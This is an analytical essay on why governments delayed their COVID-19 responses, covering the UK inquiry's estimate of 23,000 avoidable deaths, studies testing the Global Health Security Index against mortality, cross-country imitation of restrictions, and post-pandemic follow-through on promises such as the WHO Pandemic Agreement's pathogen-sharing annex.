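Delay matters more in an epidemic than in most emergencies because infections can grow exponentially. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) describes the models his group at Imperial College London built for the government. In a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated in hindsight that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020.

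Infections that double every 4.2 days increase about 3.2-fold in a week, and those that double every 3.7 days increase about 3.7-fold. If a government imposes the same restrictions a week later, and nothing else slows the virus in the meantime, the epidemic will therefore be three to four times as large. Acting a week earlier would prevent roughly 70% of the infections.

Hospital figures make the delay worse because they reflect earlier infections, so a minister who waits for hospitals to fill up before acting will act too late. Suppose people reach hospital 12 days after infection, and infections double every four days. If hospitals admit 100 patients today, those patients caught the virus three doublings ago, and eight times as many people are catching it now. Even if infections stopped tomorrow, daily admissions would still climb to 800.

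Scientists also waited for certainty. Ferguson told the inquiry that SAGE and its modelling group wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams, which delayed confirmation of some important findings. This is good practice in most research because it catches mistakes, but when infections double every four days, they grow by 68% during a three-day wait for another team's estimate. The harm a false alarm would do can still justify some checking, but the checking has to be very quick.

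### The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths

The inquiry's best-known finding is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March. The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson, 2021).

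The researchers used a compartmental model, which divides the population into groups such as people who could catch the virus, people who have it, hospital patients and people who have recovered or died. People move between these groups at rates that depend on how much contact they have. The researchers adjusted the rates until the results matched regional data on deaths, hospital patients and test results, then reran the epidemic with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), so locking down a week earlier might have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

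The calculation assumes that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they obeyed the real one. That is uncertain, because another week of frightening news may have made people more willing to stay at home. The calculation also covers only the first wave. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so it may have only postponed some deaths. This effect was probably modest, since the same paper estimates that at most about 22% of people in any English region had caught the virus by December 2020, and many of those infections came after the first wave.

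The fall from 48,600 to 25,600, just under half, is smaller than the doubling times imply. It is a factor of 1.9, which corresponds to infections doubling only every seven and a half days during the week of delay. The most likely reason is that people had already begun to reduce their contacts, either after the advice of 16 March or on their own initiative, so the final week before the lockdown was less damaging than the week before it.

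Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They were right about the wording of the executive summary, which said modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official figures, complained in February 2026, and Connah (2026), the inquiry's secretary, then accepted that the word was too definitive. The full report uses "estimated" and "could have". Connah also wrote that the published paper did not make clear that it accounted for voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown. He maintained that the main conclusion rests on all the evidence, not on one model, and that most of this evidence favoured a lockdown one week earlier.

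A more fundamental challenge is that infections may have peaked before 23 March. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the statistician Simon Wood (2021) used dates of death to estimate when people were infected, and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began. Knock and colleagues concluded instead that only the lockdown consistently brought the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) below one. Neither study measured infections directly, because the UK was testing so few people at the time.

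This disagreement affects the inquiry's finding that the mandatory lockdown "might have been" shorter or unnecessary if advisory measures had come earlier. If Wood is right, the advice and people's own caution were already working, and giving the advice sooner might well have been enough. If Knock and colleagues are right, advice alone would have slowed the epidemic without reversing it, which would have given the government time to expand testing, but a lockdown might still have been necessary later. The inquiry relies on the Knock model to estimate deaths, so its finding that lockdown might have been avoided needs more support than that model provides. The wording "might have been" is about as strong as the evidence allows.

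### Too late, too much or both

Some critics think the worst mistake was to impose the restrictions at all. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that governments abandoned their own plans in early 2020 and adopted drastic measures without weighing the costs. They point out that experts had studied such measures before the pandemic and found little good evidence for them. In 2019, for example, WHO guidance on pandemic influenza advised against closing borders or quarantining exposed people in any circumstances. Macedo and Lee also find that US states with longer restrictions did not have lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines were available. They believe officials and scientists treated reasonable dissent as dangerous, which made mistakes harder to correct.

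The first argument is partly another case of planning for the wrong disease. The WHO guidance dealt with influenza, which usually spreads from one person to the next faster than the original form of COVID-19 did, leaving less time to trace and isolate contacts. But Macedo and Lee are right that an emergency doesn't make the evidence for a measure any stronger.

The comparison of states is hard to interpret. The first wave hit New York before most people had changed their behaviour, while other states had warning. States with severe outbreaks also had more reason to impose restrictions, which can make restrictions look useless even if they work. And people in states with few rules often stayed at home anyway. The comparison is weak evidence that reducing contact failed to save lives, but better evidence against the view that longer legal restrictions always saved many more lives.

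The UK inquiry rejects the claim that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake. It found that all four governments had clear advice to act by then, and that doing nothing more would have led to an unacceptable number of deaths. But it agrees with some complaints about how the governments used their powers. None had a plan for ending the lockdown when they began it, and they gave too little thought to its foreseeable harm to vulnerable people. Macedo and Lee's concern about costs also applies to the estimate of 23,000 deaths, which doesn't include the costs of an earlier lockdown or the savings if it had ended sooner.

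The two criticisms are more compatible than they appear. A government that restricts contact while infections are few may be able to use milder or shorter measures, whereas one that waits until hospitals are about to fill up has little choice but to close almost everything. On this view, the British government did more in late March than most people had predicted partly because it had done too little in February. Macedo and Lee would reply that even early restrictions need to justify their costs, and the inquiry did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits.

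### Tracing a decision to its cause

Inquiries can trace how a warning moved through government, though with the benefit of hindsight. It is much harder to show that handling the warning differently would have changed the outcome, because an inquiry usually examines only one country and one epidemic.

The UK inquiry could partly address this problem by comparing four governments over several waves. In March 2020, poor information was a plausible excuse. By the autumn, governments had far more testing and the experience of a first wave, yet most were late again. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" didn't begin until 23 October. In England, the government brought in weak restrictions despite warnings, then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided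 a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Ignorance alone can't explain the delays. Reluctance to accept definite harm now to avoid possible harm later fits both waves better.

The comparison is limited because the four countries differed in population density and in when infections arrived. Their governments were also not independent of one another, since all of them relied heavily on SAGE and on money from London. They did eventually learn, and when the Delta variant emerged in 2021, all four postponed easing restrictions to give more people time to get vaccinated.

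Interviews can reveal attitudes before a disaster, when officials don't yet know which warnings will prove correct. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed people who work on the governance of risks from emerging technologies. The interviewees included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from civil society and business. Nathan and Hyams grouped the responses into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. They conclude that there is value in treating global catastrophic risks as a single governance problem, and in reforms below the national level.

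Scepticism may be an obstacle that the COVID-19 inquiries could easily miss, because British officials did not doubt that pandemics happen. Officials who work on newer dangers may not accept that a global catastrophe is worth planning for. If so, better exercises and clearer responsibilities would not be enough to make them act. The interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, because the participants were not a random sample and may have given the answers they thought a professional should give.

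## Cross-country data: preparedness scores, speed and scale of the COVID-19 response

Researchers need to compare many countries to find out whether better-prepared governments generally protected their people better. They could measure preparedness using scores for 195 countries' epidemic readiness, which a group of organisations published in October 2019, about two months before the first reports from Wuhan. Hindsight could not have influenced those scores, so they are a rare record of what experts expected.

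### A ranking from October 2019

The Global Health Security Index came from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a research firm now called Economist Impact. Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021) describe its method in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index*. Analysts used public information alone to answer 140 questions about each country, then combined the answers into a score out of 100. Five of the six question categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick and complying with international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers broader weaknesses such as ineffective government, inequality and low public confidence.

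The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2. The average score was 40.2, and the Index concluded that no country was fully prepared. A reader at the time could therefore have predicted that every government would struggle in a pandemic, but that the American and British governments would struggle less than most.

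The first prediction held up well, but the second soon looked absurd. In April 2020, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* tried to correct the impression that a top score meant a country was ready. It pointed out that, before the pandemic, the United States had ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. These were real warnings, but the country still ranked first overall, so the overall score gives public confidence very little weight.

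Because the analysts relied on public information, they could confirm that a country had a stockpile or a plan, but not that either would work. In a later account of what went wrong in the United States, the GHS Index team noted that the government had not sufficiently refilled its national stockpile of protective equipment after the 2009 influenza pandemic. The team wrote that American leaders were overconfident and did not check whether the capacities they had on paper would work.

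Rose and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisations behind the Index, deny that it was ever a forecast. They compare it to a fire safety survey, in which an inspector can count a building's alarms and evacuation drills but cannot know whether people will leave when the alarm sounds. This is a reasonable defence of a low correlation between scores and outcomes, but it would not explain the highest-scoring countries having the worst outcomes, as seemed to have happened in 2020.

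### Why high scores first went with more deaths

Researchers tested the Index by correlating countries' scores with their death rates. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and should be negative if preparation saves lives. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 in the first months of the pandemic. The correlation for the WHO's own preparedness assessment was 0.37. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that most tests published by 2022 had similar results, and that the Index had failed its first real-life test in the pandemic.

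Part of the problem was that these researchers tested the Index too soon. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (Goldschmidt, 2022) tracked 20 European countries through 2020 and 2021. In July 2020, the correlation between their scores and their COVID-19 death rates was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of that year, and it fell to −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from being among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 to being among the five with the highest a year later.

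Goldschmidt compares this to an invasion in which some castles look well defended only because the attackers have not reached them yet. Several early studies praised Vietnam, which had a middling preparedness score. Its daily case counts were mostly in single digits until April 2021 but exceeded 13,000 by that September. The comparison is a little unfair to countries that held out until vaccines arrived, since delay could save lives. Goldschmidt's sample is also small, and in July 2021 income per person was as good a predictor of a country's excess deaths as its preparedness score.

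Two other distortions affect comparisons between rich and poor countries. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Rich countries also record deaths more completely. To see how much these distortions can matter, suppose that a country with a high score keeps the death rate in every age group at half that of a country with a low score.

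| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people under 65 | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over | 500 | 1,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people of all ages | 108 | 59 |

People of any given age are half as likely to die in the high-scoring country, yet its overall death rate is nearly twice as high. The comparative mortality ratio corrects for this by dividing the low-scoring country's actual death rate by the rate it would have had if its people had died at the high-scoring country's rates at each age. The actual rate is 59 per 100,000 and the hypothetical one is about 30, so the ratio is 2, which is the true difference in risk. But if officials in the low-scoring country recorded only half of the deaths, the ratio would fall to 1 and the two countries would look equally safe.

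Both corrections change the estimates in real data. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares COVID-19 death rates 300 days after each country's first case, among countries with similar incomes. Each 10% increase in preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. The associated death rate was 7% lower with an adjustment for unrecorded deaths, and 10% lower with a further adjustment for age. Only the last difference was close to statistically significant.

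### Excess deaths and the 2023 reanalysis

Rose and colleagues compared countries' excess deaths, a measure that avoids having to decide who died of COVID-19, over the first 500 days of each country's epidemic. They tested parts of the Index alongside outside factors such as corruption and geography, and found that the outside factors mattered most. Countries perceived as one point less corrupt, on a scale from 0 to 100, had 3.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people after 500 days. Islands had about 121 fewer per 100,000 than other countries. Countries with experience of SARS or MERS had fewer deaths for the first 300 days, but this advantage had almost disappeared by day 500, perhaps because other governments had caught up.

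Better scores on some of the Index's measures were unexpectedly associated with more excess deaths. Countries that had rehearsed their response plans, for example, had slightly more. Rose and colleagues attribute this to crude scoring, since 73% of countries had scored zero for rehearsals and the rest could score only 50 or 100. They also chose which parts of the Index to keep by repeatedly discarding those with the weakest statistical relationship to deaths. That method tends to make the remaining relationships look more reliable than they are, so the individual results need caution.

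Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, compared preparedness with excess deaths in 183 countries and adjusted for age. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. To adjust for age, they calculated comparative mortality ratios with the United States as the reference country. The correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was 0.11 before the adjustment, which is too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it.

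This moderate correlation means that differences in scores account for about 15% of the variation in the ratios, but the association is still large enough to matter. After Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. If that held across the scale, a 20-point difference would correspond to a ratio 0.84 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the Index, which its makers compiled during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave almost the same results.

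The finding depends heavily on whose estimate of excess deaths is right. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and The Economist, the link between preparedness and deaths disappeared. Many countries in Africa and Asia do not register most deaths, so IHME, the WHO and The Economist all used statistical models to fill the gaps. For countries with low preparedness scores, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and Economist models rely too much on reported COVID-19 deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that put the true number at ten times the reported one. They may be right, but a model that predicts deaths from a country's general characteristics could also create the correlation itself if those characteristics resemble what the Index measures.

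The reanalysis also has a possible conflict of interest. Three of its eight authors worked at NTI, and the senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, had worked at the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to create the Index. The paper did report the check that undermined its result, but NTI's press release, *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*, omitted both the check and the paper's description of the correlation as moderate.

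The United States remained an outlier. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* reported that 62 countries had lower mortality ratios. On IHME's estimates, that still puts the United States ahead of roughly two-thirds of the countries analysed, although the ratios for many of them are little more than informed guesses. Among the 57 high-income countries, where the data are better, it ranked 41st. Ledesma and colleagues attributed this to conflicting state measures, rules that held back testing and inconsistent messages to the public.

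### Preparation or general capacity

Even if countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer deaths, their preparations for a pandemic might not be the reason. Wealthy countries with competent governments tend to score well on almost everything, and might have coped better than others even without a pandemic plan.

The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoided the dispute over modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the relationship was no longer statistically significant within either group in most years. They conclude that the Index mainly reflects a country's general capacity. However,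 the groups were small, which would make a real effect hard to detect, and the poorest countries are mostly missing because they lack the records. Preparation may still have helped, but probably by less than the comparison of all countries suggests.

Results for the separate parts of the Index were similar. Ledesma and colleagues found that the risk environment was the category most strongly correlated with mortality, at −0.59, and the only one whose correlation held with all three estimates of deaths. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60. Correlations were much weaker for the measures most like emergency preparation: −0.27 for response planning, −0.12 for rehearsing the plans and −0.03 for emergency operations. When Jang and colleagues put all six categories into a single model, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly related to deaths in 2021.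 A health ministry can buy early detection but not an effective government, at least not quickly.

In a preprint, *Global Health Security Index Scores are associated with Covid-19 Pandemic Health and Macroeconomic Outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2024) analysed islands separately from other countries. The correlation between preparedness scores and age-standardised excess deaths was −0.53 for countries that were not islands. For islands it was −0.17, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Islands had slightly lower scores on average, but less than a third of the excess mortality. Many of them could keep the virus out by closing their borders, which would have made their hospitals and laboratories less important. Boyd has some interest in the result, since the New Zealand government had turned down his offer to study border closure, but Rose and colleagues had also found a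 large advantage for islands.

### What such a score can be expected to predict

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics judged these indices by the wrong standard. Some of their objections to the criticism are statistical. Total deaths as of a single date do not show changes over time, differences between groups within a country, or the social and economic costs of the response. Comparing countries at one moment is also a poor way to measure the effect of policies that governments kept changing.

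Stoto and colleagues see capacities as necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient, because a laboratory network, for example, helps only if leaders decide to use it and the public cooperates. The indices capture neither of these well, but the researchers' main argument is that the purpose of the scores doesn't require them to. The WHO designed its assessments to hold governments to their treaty obligations and to show donors where money is needed. A government can promise its neighbours that it will build a laboratory, but it can't sensibly promise to have good leaders or a trusting population.

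This is a persuasive reason for a health ministry to fill in the questionnaire. It is less helpful to the Independent Panel, which wanted a measure that could reveal where decision-making might fail in a real crisis, and it does not reassure a citizen who took first place in a ranking as a sign of safety. "Necessary" is also too strong. Some islands with low scores had few excess deaths in the first two years, so a country could sometimes manage without the capacities that the Index measures if it was surrounded by sea and willing to close its border.

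Following countries over time may be a better test than ranking them once. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, used data from 191 countries in a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in one group with changes in another. They concluded that progress on health security made health systems more resilient during the pandemic. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between scores and deaths, but it can't show whether a particular government will act in time.

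### Governments that moved together

Much of the evidence on when and how governments acted in early 2020 comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of each country's daily restrictions. Its researchers rated each type of restriction on a scale from 0 to 3 and noted whether it applied nationwide or only in certain areas. They combined the ratings into a stringency index, in which banning crowds counts for more than advising people to avoid them.

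In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) used the tracker to study the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Four of the five common measures they examined, including school closures and bans on public events, spread to about 80% of these countries within two weeks in March. The countries differed widely in the age of their populations, the strength of their hospitals and the number of people already infected, so we would expect the dates to be more spread out if each government had been responding to its own situation.

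Sebhatu and colleagues tested whether governments copied one another. They estimated how quickly a country adopted a measure as more countries in its region did so, and concluded that other countries' decisions strongly influenced when a country acted. Stronger democracies were slower to impose restrictions but responded more to what nearby countries did. One reason to copy is that ministers don't know whether a measure will work and don't want to have done nothing while others acted.

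Imitation can produce a long delay followed by a rush. Suppose ten neighbouring governments are all reluctant to be the first to close schools. One does so because its hospitals are filling up. A second is willing to follow one neighbour, a third to follow two, and so on. If each takes a day to react, all ten close their schools within ten days, whatever the state of their own outbreaks. The first acts late, and the tenth may act when it has hardly any cases. This would help explain why preparedness scores are such poor predictors of when governments acted. It would also help explain why some central European countries had such mild first waves, since they may have copied restrictions that worse-hit countries had adopted too late.

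Governments may have acted at similar times without imitating one another, because the same news reached all of them in March, including pictures of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy and, on 16 March, influential projections from Imperial College London. Sebhatu and colleagues recognised this problem, so they checked whether nearby countries had more influence than distant ones. But neighbours also infect one another, so some of the apparent copying was probably governments learning about their own risk. When few people could get a test, official case counts were a poor guide to how far the virus had spread, and a minister might reasonably have treated an outbreak across the border as the best available warning of one at home.

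Governments seem to have copied one another in tightening COVID restrictions but not in lifting them. This finding comes from *Decision-Making in the Dark*, by Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, as reported in PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*. The study examined daily data for OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022, according to its 2025 abstract. If the finding is right, pressure from abroad could help bring restrictions in but did little to remove them, which may have made the response last longer than governments intended.

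### Larger than anyone had planned

Most OECD governments did not impose their main restrictions until March, and by mid-March more than six weeks had passed since the WHO declared an emergency. This was late by almost any standard for countries with large undetected outbreaks, but the delay mattered less for countries that had few infections and used the time to prepare.

Governments then went far beyond earlier plans such as Britain's influenza strategy. The Global Health Security Index, like the WHO's 2019 guidance, had discouraged border closures. It marked countries down if they had restricted trade or travel without international support during an earlier outbreak, and only ten of the 195 countries lost any marks. Within months, governments across the world were restricting movement across and inside their borders. By May 2020, more than 100 countries had passed emergency laws that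 gave more power to the executive, according to an estimate that Sebhatu and colleagues cite. A larger response was not necessarily a better one, since the same estimate put 82 countries at medium or high risk of lasting damage to their democracies.

Governments also spent heavily. In the January 2021 update to its *Fiscal Monitor*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the world's fiscal support at nearly $14 trillion. About $6 trillion of this was loans, guarantees and investments in companies, much of which governments might get back or never have to pay. The remaining $7.8 trillion or so was extra spending and forgone taxes, about $1,000 per person worldwide. Rich countries accounted for most of it, so the average doesn't show what people in poor countries received. Governments devised much of this support in a few weeks. Those whose plans did not foresee workplace closures had no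 reason to budget for lost wages in advance.

Most of the money was relief, which governments find easier to fund than prevention. Even so, few people who had watched them neglect their stockpiles and laboratories would have predicted relief on this scale. Many governments acted later than they should have, in the judgment of the experts who reviewed their conduct afterwards, and then did far more than pre-2020 plans suggested. Someone who relied on those plans and on the Index in January 2020 would have expected the best-prepared governments to act sooner than they did, and to do much less once they acted.

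## Audits after the pandemic: what was promised, built and dropped

In June 2026, the WHO wrote in an open letter to world leaders that humanity, after so many deaths from COVID-19, had resolved that it "would not face such a day again unprepared" (*Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations*, allAfrica, 2026). By then governments had had more than six years to keep that promise. Their record is mixed, and it fits neither of the usual theories about how disasters affect policy.

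### Focusing events and the cycle of panic and neglect

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the more hopeful theory in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event, in his sense, is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse to come. It hits a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Such an event briefly gives people who want reform an advantage over those who prefer the status quo. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example, because Congress had argued about oil pollution for years and passed a law the year after the spill. Birkland does not claim that attention guarantees reform, since much depends on whether organised groups have a proposal ready and agree on what went wrong.

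COVID-19 fits this definition awkwardly. It developed over weeks, officials had warnings before most of the public did, and it harmed people everywhere. An oil spill has an obvious culprit and victims who mostly want the same thing, whereas after the pandemic some Americans wanted stricter rules next time and others wanted far fewer.

One pessimistic theory is that governments go through a "cycle of panic and neglect", making an effort during each scare and then forgetting about it. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to track readiness for health emergencies, used the phrase in its first report, three months before the first news from Wuhan. The board reviewed recommendations made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all, according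 to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019).

If governments fall short because they forget, we would expect them to fund their promises at first and let them lapse as memories fade. Measures that they drop during the emergency, or later reverse on purpose, need another explanation.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The most ambitious promise was a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to be legally binding. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet because the Assembly postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex would set the terms on which countries share dangerous pathogens and receive the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them.

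Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended it to the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, and three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only forty, took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would begin to apply in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 emerged.

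A country that finds a new virus helps the world most by publishing the genetic sequence at once, so that scientists everywhere can start work. But the country then loses its bargaining power, because a company abroad can design a vaccine without dealing with it, and richer governments can outbid it for the doses.

African negotiators have past grievances in mind. Paramoer (2026), in *Africa should protect the value of its pathogen data*, recalls that South Africa was met with travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. She also cites Inmazeb, an Ebola treatment that the American company Regeneron developed using sequence information from a patient in Guinea. Guinea received none of the revenue. Campaigners quoted in Capital FM's *African Groups Warn Open Pathogen Access Route Could Undercut Benefit-Sharing* (2026) say that Africa received less than 3% of the world's COVID-19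 vaccine supplies, despite having about 17% of its people. These examples come from advocates, but they explain why promises of goodwill no longer satisfy many governments.

Under the main agreement, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least half of this and sell the rest at affordable prices. But the annex has yet to define "participating manufacturer". If the companies that joined made only half of the world's doses, the WHO would get access to only 10% of the total.

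Much of the argument is therefore about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they obtained a pathogen or its sequence, according to Buder (2026), *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that such contracts would burden scientists who may never sell anything, slow research, and tempt companies to get their samples elsewhere. When the Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, it told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, which makes it harder to fall back on voluntary promises. Negotiators have not yet agreed what the contracts should say or when they should apply.

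By July 2026 there were two rival designs for access to samples and data. The Africa Group's federated model would keep samples and raw data in the countries or regions that provided them. Before getting access, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the provider and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes of access. The designs have more in common than the rhetoric suggests, as both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, binding contracts, and permanent identifiers linking each sequence to its source sample.

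However, an identifier is of little use if nobody knows who downloaded the sequence. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July round that developed countries have pressed for anonymous access, and that poorer countries object because they could not then enforce anything. Some delegates argue that manufacturers will find the sequences anyway. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported the answer Pakistan gave for its region in November, that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

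Negotiators also disagree about how early the duties should begin. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September round for the Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries. It reports that some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without committing to share products at that stage. Many countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want a risk assessment first, arguing that scientists sometimes find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody.

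The delay has little to do with forgetting. Delegates have met repeatedly since July 2025 and are still arguing over clauses that would cost companies and governments substantial sums. Some people welcome the delay. An opinion article, Daily Maverick's *Hantavirus shows wisdom of South Africa’s position on pathogen access* (2026), called the missed deadline "a good thing" because the text on offer guaranteed so little. The response gap is at least a year by the WHO's view of what governments ought to do, but people who think a weak annex would lock in the inequality of 2021 would see signing it as the failure.

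### What the United States did with its promises

In March 2021, the Biden administration asked Congress for $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics, less than 1% of the roughly $4.6 trillion Congress provided for pandemic relief. The House cut the sum heavily before passing the Build Back Better bill that November, when COVID-19 was killing about a thousand Americans a day. The bill failed in the Senate, and its successor, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, had no comparable money for preparedness.

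A better explanation than panic and neglect is that preparedness was competing with childcare, climate and health insurance in one bill whose total had to shrink, and that it had fewer organised defenders. The theory of panic and neglect fits the timing poorly, because legislators could hardly have forgotten a pandemic that was still going on. The competition for money is closer to Birkland's view of how reforms fail.

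Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, and it opened in 2023. The Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025.

The rules on risky pathogen research have changed direction several times. The main worry is an accident in gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. Concern predated COVID-19 but grew much stronger because of the unresolved question of whether the virus escaped from a laboratory.

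The federal government issued a stricter policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order went further than any federal action since 2014, so the government did not ignore the danger. But without a settled definition of the suspended research, laboratories are unsure what they may do, and a later president can easily revoke the order. Nate Soares, who works on risks from artificial intelligence, has treated the weak early response to the risks of this research as a guide to how governments would handle other warnings.

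In 2023, the US government announced a $5 billion programme for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, and his department moved money to an older method that uses inactivated whole viruses. mRNA vaccines are useful in an emergency because they can be developed quickly. Moderna shipped its first trial doses about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020.

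The United States has also left the WHO, effective 22 January 2026, and rejected the latest changes to the international health rules, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the Pandemic Agreement from the Canadian outlet Rebel News. The United States had been the largest donor to the WHO, which cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. American negotiators had already left the treaty talks in early 2025. American companies could in principle still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government will not press them to.

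Most of this was deliberate rather than neglectful, since a government has to decide to cancel contracts and leave an international body. Many of the voters who supported that government had resented the restrictions of 2020, thought that journalists had exaggerated the danger and lost confidence in health officials. They concluded from the pandemic that public health authorities had too much power. The familiar cycle of panic and neglect does not account for this kind of backlash, because these people remember the disaster well and draw the opposite conclusion to the reformers.

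### A law for catastrophes in general

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act defines global catastrophic risk in American law and, unusually, covers more than the most recent disaster. It gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to report on these risks. It then required the federal government to add to its emergency plans a strategy for keeping civilians alive and supplied after a catastrophe, set out in an annex, to test that strategy in an exercise, and to send recommendations to Congress.

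RAND, a research institute, published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. It covered six threats and concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

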